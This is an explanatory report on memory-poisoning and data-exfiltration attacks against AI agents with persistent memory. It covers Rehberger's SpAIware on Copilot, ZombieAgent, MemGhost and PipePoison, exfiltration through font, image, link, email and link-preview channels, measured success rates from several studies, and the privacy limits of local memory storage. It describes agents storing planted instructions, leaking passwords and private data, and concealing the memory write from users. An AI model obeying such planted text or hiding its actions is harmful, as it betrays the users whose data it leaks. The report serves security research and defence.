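Rehberger repeated the SpAIware attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot in late 2025. The user uploaded what looked like a biography of Albert Einstein, which triggered the memory write through the delayed method Rehberger had used on Gemini. The planted memory applied only when the user entered a password or code. Copilot then displayed a preview of a small web page whose text used a font from the attacker's server, and the request for the font included the password or code in its URL.

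Copilot already removed image tags from these previews, but the rules for fonts were looser. Microsoft reported the memory attack fixed on 6 December 2025 and the font leak on 5 March 2026. As of April 2026, Microsoft's documentation said that changes to Copilot's memory produced no audit log entries, so a company's security staff could not look up when a memory had been planted.

Rehberger also found the two weaknesses this attack needs in Microsoft's consumer Copilot. An uploaded file could write to its memory, and the version in the Edge browser could send all of a user's stored memories to an outside server. He could not establish that both weaknesses had existed at the same time, because Microsoft may have fixed the first before it introduced the browser tool. A lasting leak requires both at once, so his findings do not prove that the full attack would have worked.

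### Ways out

Each outbound channel in these cases lets the agent choose something an outsider can observe, although the channels look different to a user. They work as follows for an assistant on a provider's servers.

| Channel | What carries the data | Where the request comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Rendered image or font | The file's web address | The user's device |
| Fetched link | The page's address, or the choice between several addresses | The provider's servers |
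| Search query | The words of the query | The provider's servers |
| Email or chat message | The message, or a link in it that an app previews | The mail or chat service, or the app that displays the message |
| Connected service | A file, post or record that the attacker can read | The provider's servers |

An agent can leak private text by fetching a web address that contains it. Varonis' *CoSnitch* (2026), the report on the Copilot Personal flaw, describes a test in which Copilot read an email containing a password from a connected Gmail account. Copilot then put the text into a web address and fetched that address as if to summarise the page. Varonis triggered this leak with a crafted link, not a planted memory. The company saw no sign that anyone had used the attack outside research.

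Search queries can also leak private data. A query that contains a user's diagnosis reveals it to whoever runs the search service, and an attacker who runs a site's search page could read what the agent types there. None of the attacks above used searches this way, but OpenAI applies its address check to both searches and page visits in Deep Research, ChatGPT's tool for long research tasks.

Email is the most direct route, because an agent that can email anyone can email private data to the attacker. Restricting the agent to the user's own address does not always prevent this theft. Willison (2026) describes a flaw in Microsoft's Copilot Cowork, which could email its user without approval. When the user viewed the message, images in it could send data to an attacker.

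Many chat apps fetch a preview of any link in a message, so a link with private data in its address leaks the data as soon as the agent's reply appears, even if nobody clicks it. According to the security company PromptArmor, the open-source agent OpenClaw had this problem by default when people used it through Telegram.

An agent can leak data through connected services even when it can reach only approved destinations. Expert Insights' *Claude AI Vulnerability Allowed Attackers to Steal Chat Data Through Hidden Prompts* describes an attack in which Claude uploaded earlier conversations to the attacker's account on Anthropic's own file service. Willison describes another case, in which an agent with access to GitHub copied material from private code repositories into a public proposal for a code change.

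### Why the user's own network shows nothing

When ChatGPT fetches a web page, the request goes from OpenAI's servers to the website without passing through the user's computer or office network. The user's device exchanges encrypted messages with OpenAI, as in any chat. A company firewall therefore cannot inspect the web request, even if the address contains stolen data. SecurityBrief's report on ZombieAgent lists firewalls, web gateways and monitoring software on employees' computers among the tools that may miss such a leak.

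Rendered images are an exception because the user's own app or browser requests them. SpAIware's traffic therefore left through the user's network, where a firewall could in principle have recorded or blocked it. Radware also tested an image version of its attack and found it less reliable and easier to block, which is one reason it concentrated on leaks from OpenAI's servers.

When data leaks from the provider's servers, only the provider can see the request on the user's side of the exchange, and even the provider may not notice it. Varonis points out that Copilot's request to the attacker's site looked like any other request to fetch a page for a summary. An investigator would need the provider's record of which memory the harness loaded, which tool the model called and what address it used.

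### Willison's three conditions

In a 2025 post, Willison argues that an attacker can steal data through an agent that has access to private data, is exposed to untrusted content and can communicate externally. He calls this combination the "lethal trifecta" and advises people who assemble their own tools to avoid it. He distrusts products advertised as detecting 95% of attacks, because he considers that rate a failing grade in web security.

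The conditions don't specify a time frame, but a widely cited rule based on them, Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025), advises developers to let an agent have no more than two of three similar properties within a session. Meta's third property is slightly wider because it also covers changing the state of a system. Under the rule, an agent that needs all three should start a new session with a fresh context or work under supervision, such as a person approving its actions.

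An agent with persistent memory may not start each session fresh. Suppose Hanna's provider follows Meta's rule. In March the assistant can read web pages but has no private data and no outbound channel. In April it can see her health information and load images but cannot open web pages. Neither session appears to have all three properties. But in April the harness loads the attacker's instruction saved in March, so that text enters the context along with the private data and a way to send it out.

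The known attacks support this reasoning, but none tests it fully. In SpAIware, Rehberger's Copilot attack and Unit 42's travel assistant attack, data leaked in a later session that involved no hostile page or file. However, those products did not separate the three conditions, so the session that read the hostile text could have leaked data too. OpenAI did try to keep memory and connectors apart, and ZombieAgent defeated that separation, but the attack's later sessions reopened the attacker's email, which exposed ChatGPT to untrusted content again.

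Willison's conditions remain useful if developers treat text saved from a web page as untrusted content for as long as it stays in memory. Every session that loads the text then meets the untrusted-content condition. This standard is hard to apply because most memory stores do not reliably record where an entry came from. A developer who cannot rule out a planted entry would have to supervise any agent that combines memory with private data and a way to send data out, including most personal assistants.

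Palo Alto Networks' *OpenClaw (formerly Moltbot, Clawdbot) May Signal the Next AI Security Crisis* (2026) proposes adding persistent memory as a fourth capability alongside private data, untrusted content and an outbound channel. The company argues that memory lets an attacker delay an attack, or plant several fragments that look harmless separately and that the agent later combines. It does not demonstrate the fragment attack. Data theft does not require memory, since single-session attacks work without it. With memory, however, the untrusted content can arrive months before the leak, although private data and an outbound channel must still be available when the leak happens.

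Memory can also supply the private data. Each day, Claude's chat assistant condenses a user's recent conversations into a short profile, which it loads into every new chat. *The Memory Heist* (Paul, 2026) describes using a website to extract details from that profile. Claude's page-fetching tool could open only addresses typed by the user, returned by a search or linked from a page it had already fetched. Paul built a site that asked AI assistants to identify their users by following links that each stood for a letter. Claude gave away his name, employer and home town in a chat that looked normal.

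According to Willison, Anthropic said it had already found the problem internally, and it stopped the tool from following links on fetched pages. Paul's attack took place entirely in one session and did not plant a memory. A user who opens a new chat and types nothing private may therefore have private data at risk, because the harness has already loaded it.

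## How often do planted memories work in tests?

In tests published in 2026, planted memories achieved the attacker's goal in between none and about nine in ten attempts. The rate depends on the model, the harness and how much work the attacker put into the text, and heavily on whether the user later brings up a related subject. Some researchers count an attack as successful once the agent acts on the memory, while others also require that the agent gave the user no hint of the memory when storing it.

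### Storage, retrieval and use

Pulipaka and colleagues measured each stage separately on six models. To test storage, they made 700 pairs, each with a document and a false memory to plant. The documents included news articles, legal filings, patents and code. In 500 pairs, the false memory was meant to affect conversation, for example through an invented brand preference, political belief or health condition. In the other 200, it was meant to affect an agent's actions, for example by making it leak data or sabotage a task. The researchers added the false memory to each document, along with a reusable attack text produced by an automated search. The user then asked an ordinary question about the document. An attack counted as successful only if a new memory entry carried the attacker's meaning.

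| Model | Memory tool, conversation | Memory tool, actions | External manager, conversation | External manager, actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 99.4% | 97.0% | 80.4% | 61.5% |
| GPT-5.5 | 99.8% | 91.5% | 75.0% | 46.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 64.2% | 6.5% | 13.6% | 5.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.6% | 67.0% | 54.2% | 59.0% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 95.0% | 81.0% | 78.8% | 65.0% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 96.2% | 88.5% | 86.4% | 82.5% |

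The external manager, which used an extraction prompt adapted from Mem0, stored fewer false memories than the models did with their own memory tools. It received only the user's question and the assistant's reply, so it could extract the attacker's claim only if the reply included it. In a smaller test on 70 documents, the manager stored 24% of the false memories when it ran on Claude Haiku 4.5 and 64% on Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite.

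These rates are for assistants without added defences, and they depend on a well-tuned attack. Pulipaka and colleagues also tried an older attack that hid the false memory in an invented user review. In the conversation tests with a memory tool, GPT-5.5 stored 4% of those memories and Sonnet 4.6 stored none, but DeepSeek stored 79%. A model that resists a simple attack may therefore still be easy to poison with a better one.

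In the memory-tool tests where Sonnet 4.6 saved nothing, it openly rejected the attempt in 42% of the conversation cases and 61% of the action cases. GPT-5.5 did so in at most 2% of cases and usually just answered the question. It sometimes identified the injected instruction in its reasoning but did not mention it in its reply. An open refusal is more useful to the user, who can then stop trusting the document.

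For the later stages, the researchers mixed 400 of the false memories with harmless ones and started new conversations without the original document. Half of the new requests were related to the false memory. A separate model chose which memories to load, and it chose the planted one for 90% to 98% of the related requests. Once loaded, the planted memory influenced 42% (GPT-5.4) to 85% (DeepSeek) of conversations. In simulated agent tasks, the assistant carried out or attempted the attacker's goal in 60% (Sonnet 4.6) to 89% (Gemini) of cases.

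The attack mostly failed when the request was unrelated to the planted memory. The selecting model loaded the memory in only 3% to 8% of these conversations and 13% to 18% of these agent tasks. Even when the memory was in their context, the models used it in at most 6% of unrelated conversations and 17% of unrelated agent tasks.

Retrieval by similarity was much worse at keeping out planted memories about agent actions. When the harness loaded the five entries most similar to the request, from a store of 40 to 60, the planted entry was among them for at least 98% of unrelated agent tasks. An instruction about handling files or running commands resembles almost anything a user might ask an agent to do.

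Data theft was among the hardest goals to plant, but agents carried it out more often than any other kind of goal once the memory was in their context. Across related and unrelated tasks, the rate ranged from 44% for Sonnet 4.6 to 67% for Gemini. Models seem more likely to reject such an instruction when they first read it in a document than when they later retrieve it from memory, recorded as one of the user's habits.

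### Multiplying the stages

Multiplying the three rates gives a rough estimate of how often the whole attack works. For GPT-5.5, with a memory about conversation and a related question, the estimate is about 50%:

0.998 × 0.92 × 0.54 ≈ 0.50

For Sonnet 4.6, with a memory about agent actions and a related task, it is about 4%:

0.065 × 0.94 × 0.60 ≈ 0.04

This calculation is exact only if each later rate comes from the attacks that survived the stage before. Here the later rates come from a fixed set of false memories, including some that the model would not store. Pulipaka and colleagues chose this design because Sonnet 4.6 stored too few memories about actions to give a reliable rate for the later stages. The estimate therefore assumes that the memories a model stores are just as likely to be retrieved and used as the ones it rejects.

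The researchers also followed individual memories through all three stages. In related conversations, the full attack on GPT-5.5 worked in 58% of cases, compared with the 50% predicted by multiplying the stage rates, mainly because the model used 61% of the planted memories that it had stored and the harness had retrieved. For Sonnet 4.6, multiplication gives 40%, but the measured rate was 52%. Part of that gap comes from the sample, since Sonnet stored 72% of the memories in this smaller set. The rest suggests that if a false memory is believable enough for a model to save, the model is also more likely to act on it later.

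For agent actions with Sonnet 4.6, the measured rate was 3%, close to the estimate of 4%. Only three of the 100 planted memories were stored, and all three worked. That is too few cases to show how Sonnet treats a planted memory once it is stored.

Across the five models in this analysis, which left out DeepSeek, the full attack worked in 41% to 74% of related conversations and 3% to 66% of related agent tasks. It worked in 0% to 1% of unrelated conversations and 0% to 5% of unrelated agent tasks. The researchers estimate that the rate for unrelated agent tasks could reach 28% with retrieval by similarity.

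The stages of an attack can also work against each other, so an attacker who improves one may gain little overall. Zang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Transferable End-to-End Optimization for Indirect Long-Term Memory Poisoning in LLM Agents*, tested four earlier attacks on four memory systems. Changes that made the attacker's text easier to retrieve also made it harder to plant, which cut the average storage rate from 59% to 47%. The memory systems also rewrote the text as they saved it, and this lowered the retrieval rate from 93% to 78%.

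Zang and colleagues then built an attack, PipePoison, that takes the whole chain into account. They tested it on 300 tasks with 12 combinations of agent software and memory system, all running GPT-5.4. On average, it achieved the attacker's goal in 73% of cases. The best of six earlier attacks, adapted to the same conditions, succeeded in 54%. Without any attack, the agents did what the attacker wanted in 0.35% of cases.

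### The same model in a different harness

GPT-5.5's near-perfect storage rate depended on its harness. Pulipaka and colleagues rebuilt the harnesses of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini from published and leaked system prompts and from their own tests of the products. They then ran each company's model in all three harnesses on 100 of the document and memory pairs.

| Model | ChatGPT-style setup | Claude-style setup | Gemini-style setup |
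|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 97% | 3% | 1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 77% | 36% | 9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 98% | 46% | 80% |

The setups differed in their system prompts, memory tools, where they placed existing memories and how they presented an uploaded document. The researchers changed all of these together, so nobody can tell from this test which mattered most. One plausible cause is that the ChatGPT-style setup passed the document as plain text, while the other two marked it as a file. The researchers also reused the attack text from the main tests, and an attacker who tuned it to the Claude-style setup might do better.

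Storage rates still varied by model. In the ChatGPT-style setup, Sonnet 4.6 stored 56% of the memories about agent actions, and GPT-5.5 stored 94%. The harness also mattered in MPBench, where OpenClaw and Hermes gave very different results with the same model.

Because a reconstructed setup could differ from the real product, Pulipaka and colleagues replayed 25 attacks on each company's live website. ChatGPT and Claude each stored the false memory in 24 cases, Kimi in 22 and Gemini in 16. Gemini sometimes reported saving a memory that did not appear in the user's list. The researchers chose only attacks that had already worked in their own tests, so the 24 out of 25 result shows that the ChatGPT and Claude reconstructions were realistic. It does not measure how often an average attack succeeds, and it covers only whether the memory was stored.

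### What happens over many sessions

*MemoryDojo* (Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2026) simulated a user who keeps giving an agent tasks after it reads a hostile page, most of them unrelated to the attacker's plan. The test used 155 sequences of tasks in office work, travel, banking and Slack. Each task ran in a new session, so only memory and the state of the user's accounts carried over. The researchers placed an attacker's instruction in one tool result, usually in the first session, and counted how many later tasks included the action the attacker wanted.

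The tests compared five open-source memory systems, mostly using the model GPT-5.6-Luna. A-MEM stores linked notes, Mem0 stores extracted facts, and Graphiti stores a graph of people, things and relations. Letta always keeps a small core memory in the context and also has a larger store. Memora links short facts to the full records they came from.

With a plain attack text, the agent did what the attacker wanted in 8% to 21% of later tasks, depending on the memory system. The researchers then tuned a text to each system, which raised the range to 9% to 46%. The table's first two columns show the tuned attack in sequences that stayed within one area of work. The last two show sequences that mixed all four areas and began with about 50 harmless sessions already in memory.

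| Memory system | Later tasks that retrieved the instruction | Later tasks that carried it out | Later tasks that carried it out, after about 50 sessions | Sequences with at least one success, after about 50 sessions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-MEM | 93.4% | 44.0% | 4.7% | 31.5% |
| Graphiti | 30.6% | 9.3% | 1.5% | 12.9% |
| Letta | 72.2% | 46.3% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Mem0 | 71.7% | 21.0% | 2.6% | 21.8% |
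| Memora | 92.8% | 29.8% | 5.3% | 45.2% |

The differences between systems arose mostly after storage. In the tuned attack, four systems stored at least part of the instruction in over 95% of sequences, and Mem0 did so in 77%. Graphiti stored it but often did not return it. In one banking sequence with the plain attack text, Graphiti's store held the attacker's text word for word, but its search returned only short facts about relations, which did not include that text. This protection was a side effect of Graphiti's design, as the system did not check for attacks.

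A planted instruction can also copy itself. If the agent follows it in a later session, the record of that session may contain the instruction, and the harness saves that record as a new entry. Yang and colleagues found such copies in all five systems. With the tuned attack, the share of retrievals that included at least one later copy ranged from 37% (Graphiti) to 63% (A-MEM). Deleting the original entry would leave those copies behind.

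A test that ends with the first session can miss many of the cases where an agent follows a planted instruction. With Mem0 and the tuned attack, the agent carried out the instruction immediately in 10% of sequences and carried it out in 21% of later tasks.

A longer history made the attack much weaker, and no system carried out the instruction in more than 5.3% of later tasks. Part of the drop from the first columns comes from mixing the four areas of work, but retrieval and success also fell for every system when Yang and colleagues compared mixed sequences with and without the history. Storage stayed about the same, so the attack weakened mainly because the planted entry had to compete with many others. Letta changed most. Without the history, it carried out the instruction in about 15% of tasks, even late in sequences of up to 60 sessions. With the history, it never did, probably because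 harmless memories had already shaped what it kept in its core memory.

The low rate per task is less reassuring when the threat is theft, because an attacker who wants one password needs to succeed only once. With Memora, the agent carried out the attacker's instruction at least once in 45% of the sequences that began with a long history. Das and colleagues also found that some planted memories still worked after 100 harmless sessions.

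PipePoison succeeded 73% of the time even in stores of 1,000 harmless memories, but Zang and colleagues always followed the attack with a question on the subject the attacker had prepared for, while Yang and colleagues let the agent carry on with whatever task came next. A large store mainly protects users who do not return to the attacker's subject. An attacker can reduce that protection by choosing a subject that comes up often, such as travel or money.

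All of these attacks plant a complete instruction or claim. *MemPoison*, a 2026 benchmark by Gao and colleagues, tests memory entries that seem harmless alone. According to Yang and colleagues' description, filters that check each entry before storage let through some entries that became harmful only when the harness retrieved them together or a later event triggered them. This supports Palo Alto Networks' earlier warning that an attacker could plant a memory in fragments.

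### One email and no second try

An attacker who sends a hostile email usually cannot see how the agent reacts, so the first attempt has to work. In *When Claws Remember but Do Not Tell*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested an attack called MemGhost under this constraint. They trained a language model to write the emails by practising on their own imitation of a personal agent. They then put one of these emails among harmless ones in an inbox on a real mail server, and the victim's agent read the inbox.

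MemGhost counted as successful only if the agent stored the false memory, gave no sign of this in its reply to the user, and behaved differently in a later session because of it. The researchers tested it on 56 cases not used in training. When the agent checked the inbox on a schedule, without the user present, MemGhost succeeded in 87.5% of cases on OpenClaw with GPT-5.4 and in 71.4% on Anthropic's Claude Code SDK with Sonnet 4.6. When the user asked the agent to check the inbox, the rates were 75.0% and 48.2%. Five simple hand-written attacks never succeeded against either model.

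These results exclude many weak attacks. Zhang and colleagues began with 200 false memories and placed each one directly in the memory of OpenClaw with GPT-5.4. They kept the 108 that changed the agent's later behaviour and discarded the other 92. This makes sense for studying how an email gets a memory into the store, but it raises the final rate. If the discarded memories had stayed in the test and failed, the 87.5% would have been about 47%:

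0.875 × 108/200 ≈ 0.47

A determined attacker would also discard memories that do not work, so the higher figure applies to a careful attack. The lower figure is a better estimate of how often an arbitrary false memory would succeed.

The success rate also depends on whether the attack stays hidden from the user. In one test, the user also asked the agent to report what it had checked and done. This reduced the success rate on OpenClaw with GPT-5.4 from 75.0% to 1.8%, mainly because the agent now revealed what had happened. It still stored the false memory in 68% of cases, and the memory changed its later behaviour in 48%. The request therefore helps only if the user reads the report, recognises the problem and deletes the entry. Verbose models revealed the attack without being asked. MiniMax-M2.5 stored the memory in 98% of cases when the user was present, but MemGhost succeeded in only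 21% because the model showed so much of its reasoning.

### How much access the attacker has

Some well-known older results come from attacks that need more access than the owner of a web page has. AgentPoison, published in 2024, requires the attacker to write directly into the agent's memory or knowledge base, as Zang and colleagues point out. Someone who can do that has already broken into the system. MINJA, from 2025, needs only ordinary conversation with the agent, but the attacker and victim must share a memory. That could happen with a company-wide assistant, but not with a personal assistant that keeps a separate memory for each user. When Zang and colleagues delivered MINJA's text through outside content instead, it worked in 48% of cases on average.

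In *InjecMEM*, Tian, Zhang and colleagues (2026) also let the attacker send a message directly to the victim's agent, but only once. The attacker could inspect the internal workings of the agent's language model. The attack made the agent give the attacker's chosen answer to later questions on a topic in 35.6% of cases with the memory system MemoryOS and 18.1% with MemGPT. MemoryOS retrieved the planted entry in 46.5% of cases, and the attack succeeded in 76.6% of those cases, which gives the overall rate of 35.6%.

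Attackers can't realistically get access to the internals of ChatGPT or Claude, but anyone can download and study an open-weight model. Tian and colleagues tuned their main attack text on a small open-weight model, the 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5. The same text failed on the 3- and 14-billion-parameter versions. After they tuned it on the 1.5- and 7-billion versions together, it worked on those two in 37% and 64%, respectively, of the cases where the system retrieved it. The result therefore matters more to people who run an open-weight model at home than to users of a hosted service.

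The other main tests give the attacker more realistic access. In those by Pulipaka, Yang and Zhang and their colleagues, the attacker can practise on a separate system but controls only some of the content that the victim's agent reads. PipePoison's average success rate of 73% assumes that the attacker also knows which agent software and memory system the victim uses. When Zang and colleagues prepared the text on three such combinations and tried it on others that shared only some parts with them, it still worked in 66% to 69% of cases.

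All of these rates apply after the agent has received the attacker's text, so they leave out the chance that it never visits the page or opens the email. That chance could be large for an obscure website. The researchers delivered the text mainly through uploaded documents, emails and simulated tool results, so there has been less direct testing of web browsing. *When Agents Remember Too Much* (2026), which tested five memory agents with emails and calendar invitations, lists web content among the channels it did not explore.

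### Newer models

Most of these results are for models that their makers have since superseded, including OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5, Anthropic's Sonnet 4.6 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. GPT-5.6-Luna, the main model in MemoryDojo, is more recent, but OpenAI has since released a newer generation.

Tests on two versions of a model suggest that switching to the newer one helps unevenly. Simple hand-written emails succeeded in up to 25% of Zhang and colleagues' cases on Claude Sonnet 4.5 and in none on Sonnet 4.6. MemGhost's success rate fell less, from 80% to 71% with scheduled inbox checks and from 71% to 48% with the user present. In Pulipaka and colleagues' tests, GPT-5.5 stored slightly fewer memories about agent actions than GPT-5.4, but it was no better at rejecting false memories about conversation and was more likely to use them in a related conversation (54% compared with 42%).

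## Which risks does storing memory on the user's own device remove?

Storing an agent's memory on the user's device removes the risks that come from a company holding all of it. It protects much less when the model runs on a provider's servers, because the harness still has to send the provider every memory the model uses. Local storage also doesn't stop a web page from planting a false memory, or malware from reading the files.

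### The local-first argument

*Local-first software* (Kleppmann, Wiggins and colleagues, 2019), a paper from the research lab Ink & Switch, describes the approach and predates AI agents with memories. In local-first software, the authoritative copy of a document is the one on the user's device, rather than the one on a server, as in cloud apps such as Google Docs. Privacy is one of the paper's seven ideals for such software, which also include speed, offline use and the user's control over the data.

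The security argument for local storage is that it avoids keeping everyone's data in one place. A hacker or rogue employee who gets into a cloud app's central database can read and alter all of its users' data, while a thief who wants the same data from personal devices has to break into them one by one. But users who store their own data also have to make their own backups and protect themselves against ransomware. Google has a world-class security team, so someone who moves data from Google to a neglected laptop may be worse off.

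*SuperLocalMemory* (Bhardwaj, 2026) applies the argument to agents and describes a free, open-source memory tool that Bhardwaj wrote. The paper lists four weaknesses of cloud memory: one customer's poisoned entries can reach others, attackers can intercept data in transit, users cannot check who wrote an entry, and they cannot take the store elsewhere to inspect it. According to the paper, local-first design eliminates all four. The last two depend more on the product than on where it keeps the data, since a hosted service could offer a full history and an export button. Local storage does protect the store itself from interception in transit, but not the memories that an agent reads from it and sends to a hosted model.

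Companies promoting local products make similar promises. Bitloops' *Local-First AI Memory Architectures* promises privacy and freedom from lock-in. MacPaw's *Mnemos*, a page for a Mac memory product still in development, has the slogan "Private by architecture, not by promise", although apps can opt in to cloud calls and syncing. Working Mind's *Security* page says in a single sentence that every byte of the user's data stays on disk and that requests go to the user's chosen model provider. The two claims conflict if the requests contain the user's data.

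### Breaches, open databases and staff

A thief who breaks into a hosted memory service can take every user's store. Local storage removes that risk, but if the agent uses a hosted model, a breach of the model provider could still expose any requests the provider has logged.

Companies also sometimes leave a database open to the internet by mistake. With local storage, there is no company database to expose, but users can make the same mistake with their own. Indenbosch (2026), in the security newsletter *The Watch Desk*, points out that local agent software makes safety depend on how users configure their machines and networks. The risk also depends on the type of database. Bhardwaj's tool keeps memories in an SQLite database, which is an ordinary file. The local version of Mem0 that he describes needs two database servers, which can accept connections from other machines if the user sets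 them up badly.

Staff access is harder to avoid. Local storage stops a provider's staff from browsing the memory store, but not from reading a conversation with a hosted model, which may repeat what the agent remembered. Cox (2026), in *Inside ‘Project Lily’*, reports that OpenAI is hiring hundreds of contractors to read real ChatGPT prompts, sometimes with the whole conversation, and rate the replies. The contractors do not see usernames, and OpenAI tries to remove personal information first, but it acknowledged that sensitive details can get through. Two ChatGPT users filed a proposed class action over the practice in September 2026, according to Law360's *OpenAI Users Say 'Strangers' Review Millions Of Private Chats*. Anthropic confirmed that it also uses human review.

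### Legal demands

A court can require a provider to keep data that its users have deleted. OpenAI normally erases deleted chats within 30 days, but in May 2025 a US court ordered it to retain its chat logs so that The New York Times, which was suing it for copyright infringement, could look for evidence in them. OpenAI's *How we're responding to The New York Times' data demands* (2025) says the order covered the Free, Plus, Pro and Team versions of ChatGPT. It also covered content sent through the API, the interface that other companies' software uses to call OpenAI's models, unless the customer had a zero-data-retention agreement.

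OpenAI's duty to keep new data ended on 26 September 2025 under a deal with the news outlets. MLex's *OpenAI freed from US chat-preservation order in discovery deal with news outlets* (2025) reports that OpenAI still had to keep the data it had already preserved, except data from the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the UK. In October 2025, OpenAI said it was storing limited data from April to September and that only a small legal and security team could access it.

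That order only required OpenAI to keep the logs, but on 5 January 2026 a federal judge upheld orders for it to hand over 20 million de-identified logs, according to Data Privacy and Security Insider's *When Chats Become Evidence* (2026). He rejected OpenAI's argument that this would invade its users' privacy, ABA Journal's *ChatGPT creator must turn over 20M chat logs in copyright litigation* reports. In July 2026 the news organisations accused OpenAI of deleting some logs and asked for sanctions, according to Law360's *OpenAI Accused Of Hiding Evidence In NYT Copyright Fight*.

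OpenAI cannot preserve or hand over a memory store that exists only on a user's laptop. However, an agent with local memory that calls OpenAI's API still sends OpenAI content, including any memories the harness puts into the request. The 2025 preservation order covered an API customer's content unless the customer had a zero-data-retention agreement. A court can also demand a local store from its owner, but the owner would usually know about the demand and could contest it.

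### Questioning an agent about other people's records

When several people share an agent's memory, one of them may be able to get the others' records just by asking. Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling Privacy Risks in LLM Agent Memory*, tested this on two agents running GPT-4o. One helped clinicians search health records and the other shopped online. Each stored 200 past user queries and retrieved the ones most similar to each new query as examples. The attacker could only send queries, and sent 30 that asked for the retrieved examples.

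| | Health records agent | Shopping agent |
|---|---|---|
| Records retrieved per query | 4 | 3 |
| Different records retrieved over 30 queries | 55 | 27 |
| Different records the attacker obtained | 50 (25% of the store) | 26 (13%) |

The agents leaked almost everything they retrieved, but the theft was limited because the attacker's queries kept retrieving the same records. A larger store leaked more records but a smaller share of the total. The health agent leaked 31 records from a store of 50 and 59 from a store of 500.

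These agents did not separate users from one another, and Wang and colleagues acknowledge that doing so would limit the attack. GPT-4o is also an old model, and a newer one might refuse more often. But even when users are separated, the separation can be weak. *The Field Guide to AI Memory*, published by MemoryPlugin, which sells a memory product, lists "one-filter tenant isolation" among the pitfalls of a memory layer. In such a design, a single condition in the database search keeps customers' entries apart, so one programming error could expose them to other customers.

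A separate store on each user's device removes this risk, as long as strangers cannot send the agent messages. *Isolated but Exposed* (2026) describes a related attack that extracts memories through an external tool the agent uses. Local storage probably does not stop this attack, because it works even when each user has a separate memory. The attack obtained up to 80% of the records when users could trigger it without limit, and 47% when they could trigger it only 20 times.

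### Why storing embeddings hides little

Some companies store only embeddings, the lists of numbers used for similarity search, because they assume nobody can turn them back into text. An agent could similarly keep embeddings in a hosted database and the text on the user's device. *How Much Do Modern Embeddings Reveal?* (2026) warns that organisations that store only embeddings to minimise the data they hold may be keeping recoverable text.

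The best-known recovery method, vec2text, trains a model to guess the text behind a vector. A second model repeatedly corrects the guess to bring its vector closer to the stolen one. According to *Inverting Multi-Vector Visual Document Indices* (2026), in 2023 this method exactly recovered 92% of 32-token texts. That is about one sentence, a common length for a saved memory. The figure may not hold for longer entries, such as stored chunks of old conversations.

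Vec2text needs 5 million pairs of texts and vectors to learn to invert a single embedding model. *Universal Zero-shot Embedding Inversion* (2025) presents a method that works on any embedding model without separate training. It recovered sensitive information from the energy company Enron's emails at a rate above 80% for every embedding model tested.

Adding random noise to the vectors makes vec2text less effective, but *Shadow Queries for Private Retrieval in Vector Databases* (2026) explains that a store can tolerate only a little noise before its searches stop working well. Another defence multiplies every vector by a secret number, but an attacker can undo that by scaling the vectors back to a standard length. A vector database therefore needs the same protection as the text it represents.

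Creating the vectors can also disclose the text. If a local store uses a hosted embedding model, the harness has to send each memory to the model's provider when saving it, even if the agent never retrieves that memory.

### What the hosted model still receives

Crawford argues in *Local Ai Memory Isn't More Private* that local storage offers no real privacy because the harness sends every memory the assistant reads to the model's provider. He promotes CogmemAi, a rival cloud memory service, but he is right about how the data flows. Kaviani, Ozdarendeli and colleagues (2026) also write in *Opal* that local memory "re-uploads relevant context on every request". The provider has often seen the information already, because the agent usually learned it in a conversation that ran on the same hosted model.

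Crawford goes too far in treating the two designs as equal, because a local store sends only the entries it retrieves. Suppose a store holds N entries and the harness retrieves k of them for each request. If every entry is equally likely to come up each time, the expected share of the store that has reached the provider after s requests is

1 − (1 − k/N)^s

The result below is for a store of 200 entries, with four retrieved per request. That size is realistic for a personal store, since a developer in Bhardwaj's pilot test had 182 memories after three months.

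| Requests | Different entries sent | Share of the store |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 37 | 18% |
| 30 | 91 | 45% |
| 100 | 173 | 87% |
| 200 | 196 | 98% |

Real requests cluster around a few subjects, so disclosure is usually slower than the formula predicts. In Wang and colleagues' test of the health agent, 30 similar queries retrieved 55 different records, compared with 91 in the table. Varied queries disclose more. With the shopping agent, which retrieved three records at a time, 50 similar queries retrieved 35 different records and 50 varied ones retrieved 84, compared with 106 from the formula. Someone who uses an assistant for everything will disclose most of a small store within months, while entries on subjects they never raise may stay private. A harness that loads its whole memory file at the start of a session discloses all of it in the first request.

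The amount of data an attacker could steal from the provider also depends on how long it keeps the requests. OpenAI says it removes API inputs and outputs from its logs after 30 days unless the law requires it to keep them. Under the table's assumptions, a user who makes one request a day would have about 91 of 200 entries in those logs at any time, whereas a breach of a hosted store would expose all 200. With zero data retention, the provider would still process the text but would keep no requests that could be stolen.

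Software on the device can also remove private details from a request before sending it. *MemPrivacy* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) uses a small local model to replace details such as email addresses with placeholders that show only what kind of information was removed. The device keeps the real values and puts them back into the reply. Across several memory systems, this reduced performance by at most 1.6%. Some of the paper's authors work for MemTensor, which develops memory software. The method seems best suited to names and account numbers, which a model rarely needs to know. But if the user asks whether two medicines are safe together, the model cannot answer without their names.

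Running the model on the device avoids these disclosures to a model provider. *LOCAL* (2026), a study of agents that learn on the user's device, notes that sending records of the agents' work to a remote server for training would weaken the privacy case for running them locally.

### Synchronisation and backups

People who use an agent on both a phone and a laptop want it to remember the same things on each. Kleppmann and colleagues note that most services for syncing devices also keep a copy on a server, which also serves as a backup. According to the entry on local-first software in Kris Yotam's wiki, some products that call themselves local-first still rely on central servers for logins, backups or syncing. *How to Implement Local-First Storage for AI Agents*, a guide from a storage company, recommends having the agent write to a local database while a second program streams every change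 to cloud storage.

If memory is backed up to a server in a form the backup company can read, the risks of a breach, staff access and legal demands return, this time through that company. This can happen without the user choosing it, since a general backup program can copy the memory folder along with everything else. An old backup may also keep entries the user has since deleted from the device.

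End-to-end encryption solves much of this problem. The device encrypts the store before uploading it and keeps the key, so the server cannot read the data. The user must keep the key safe, because the backup is useless without it. This encryption does not protect data sent to a hosted model, which needs readable text.

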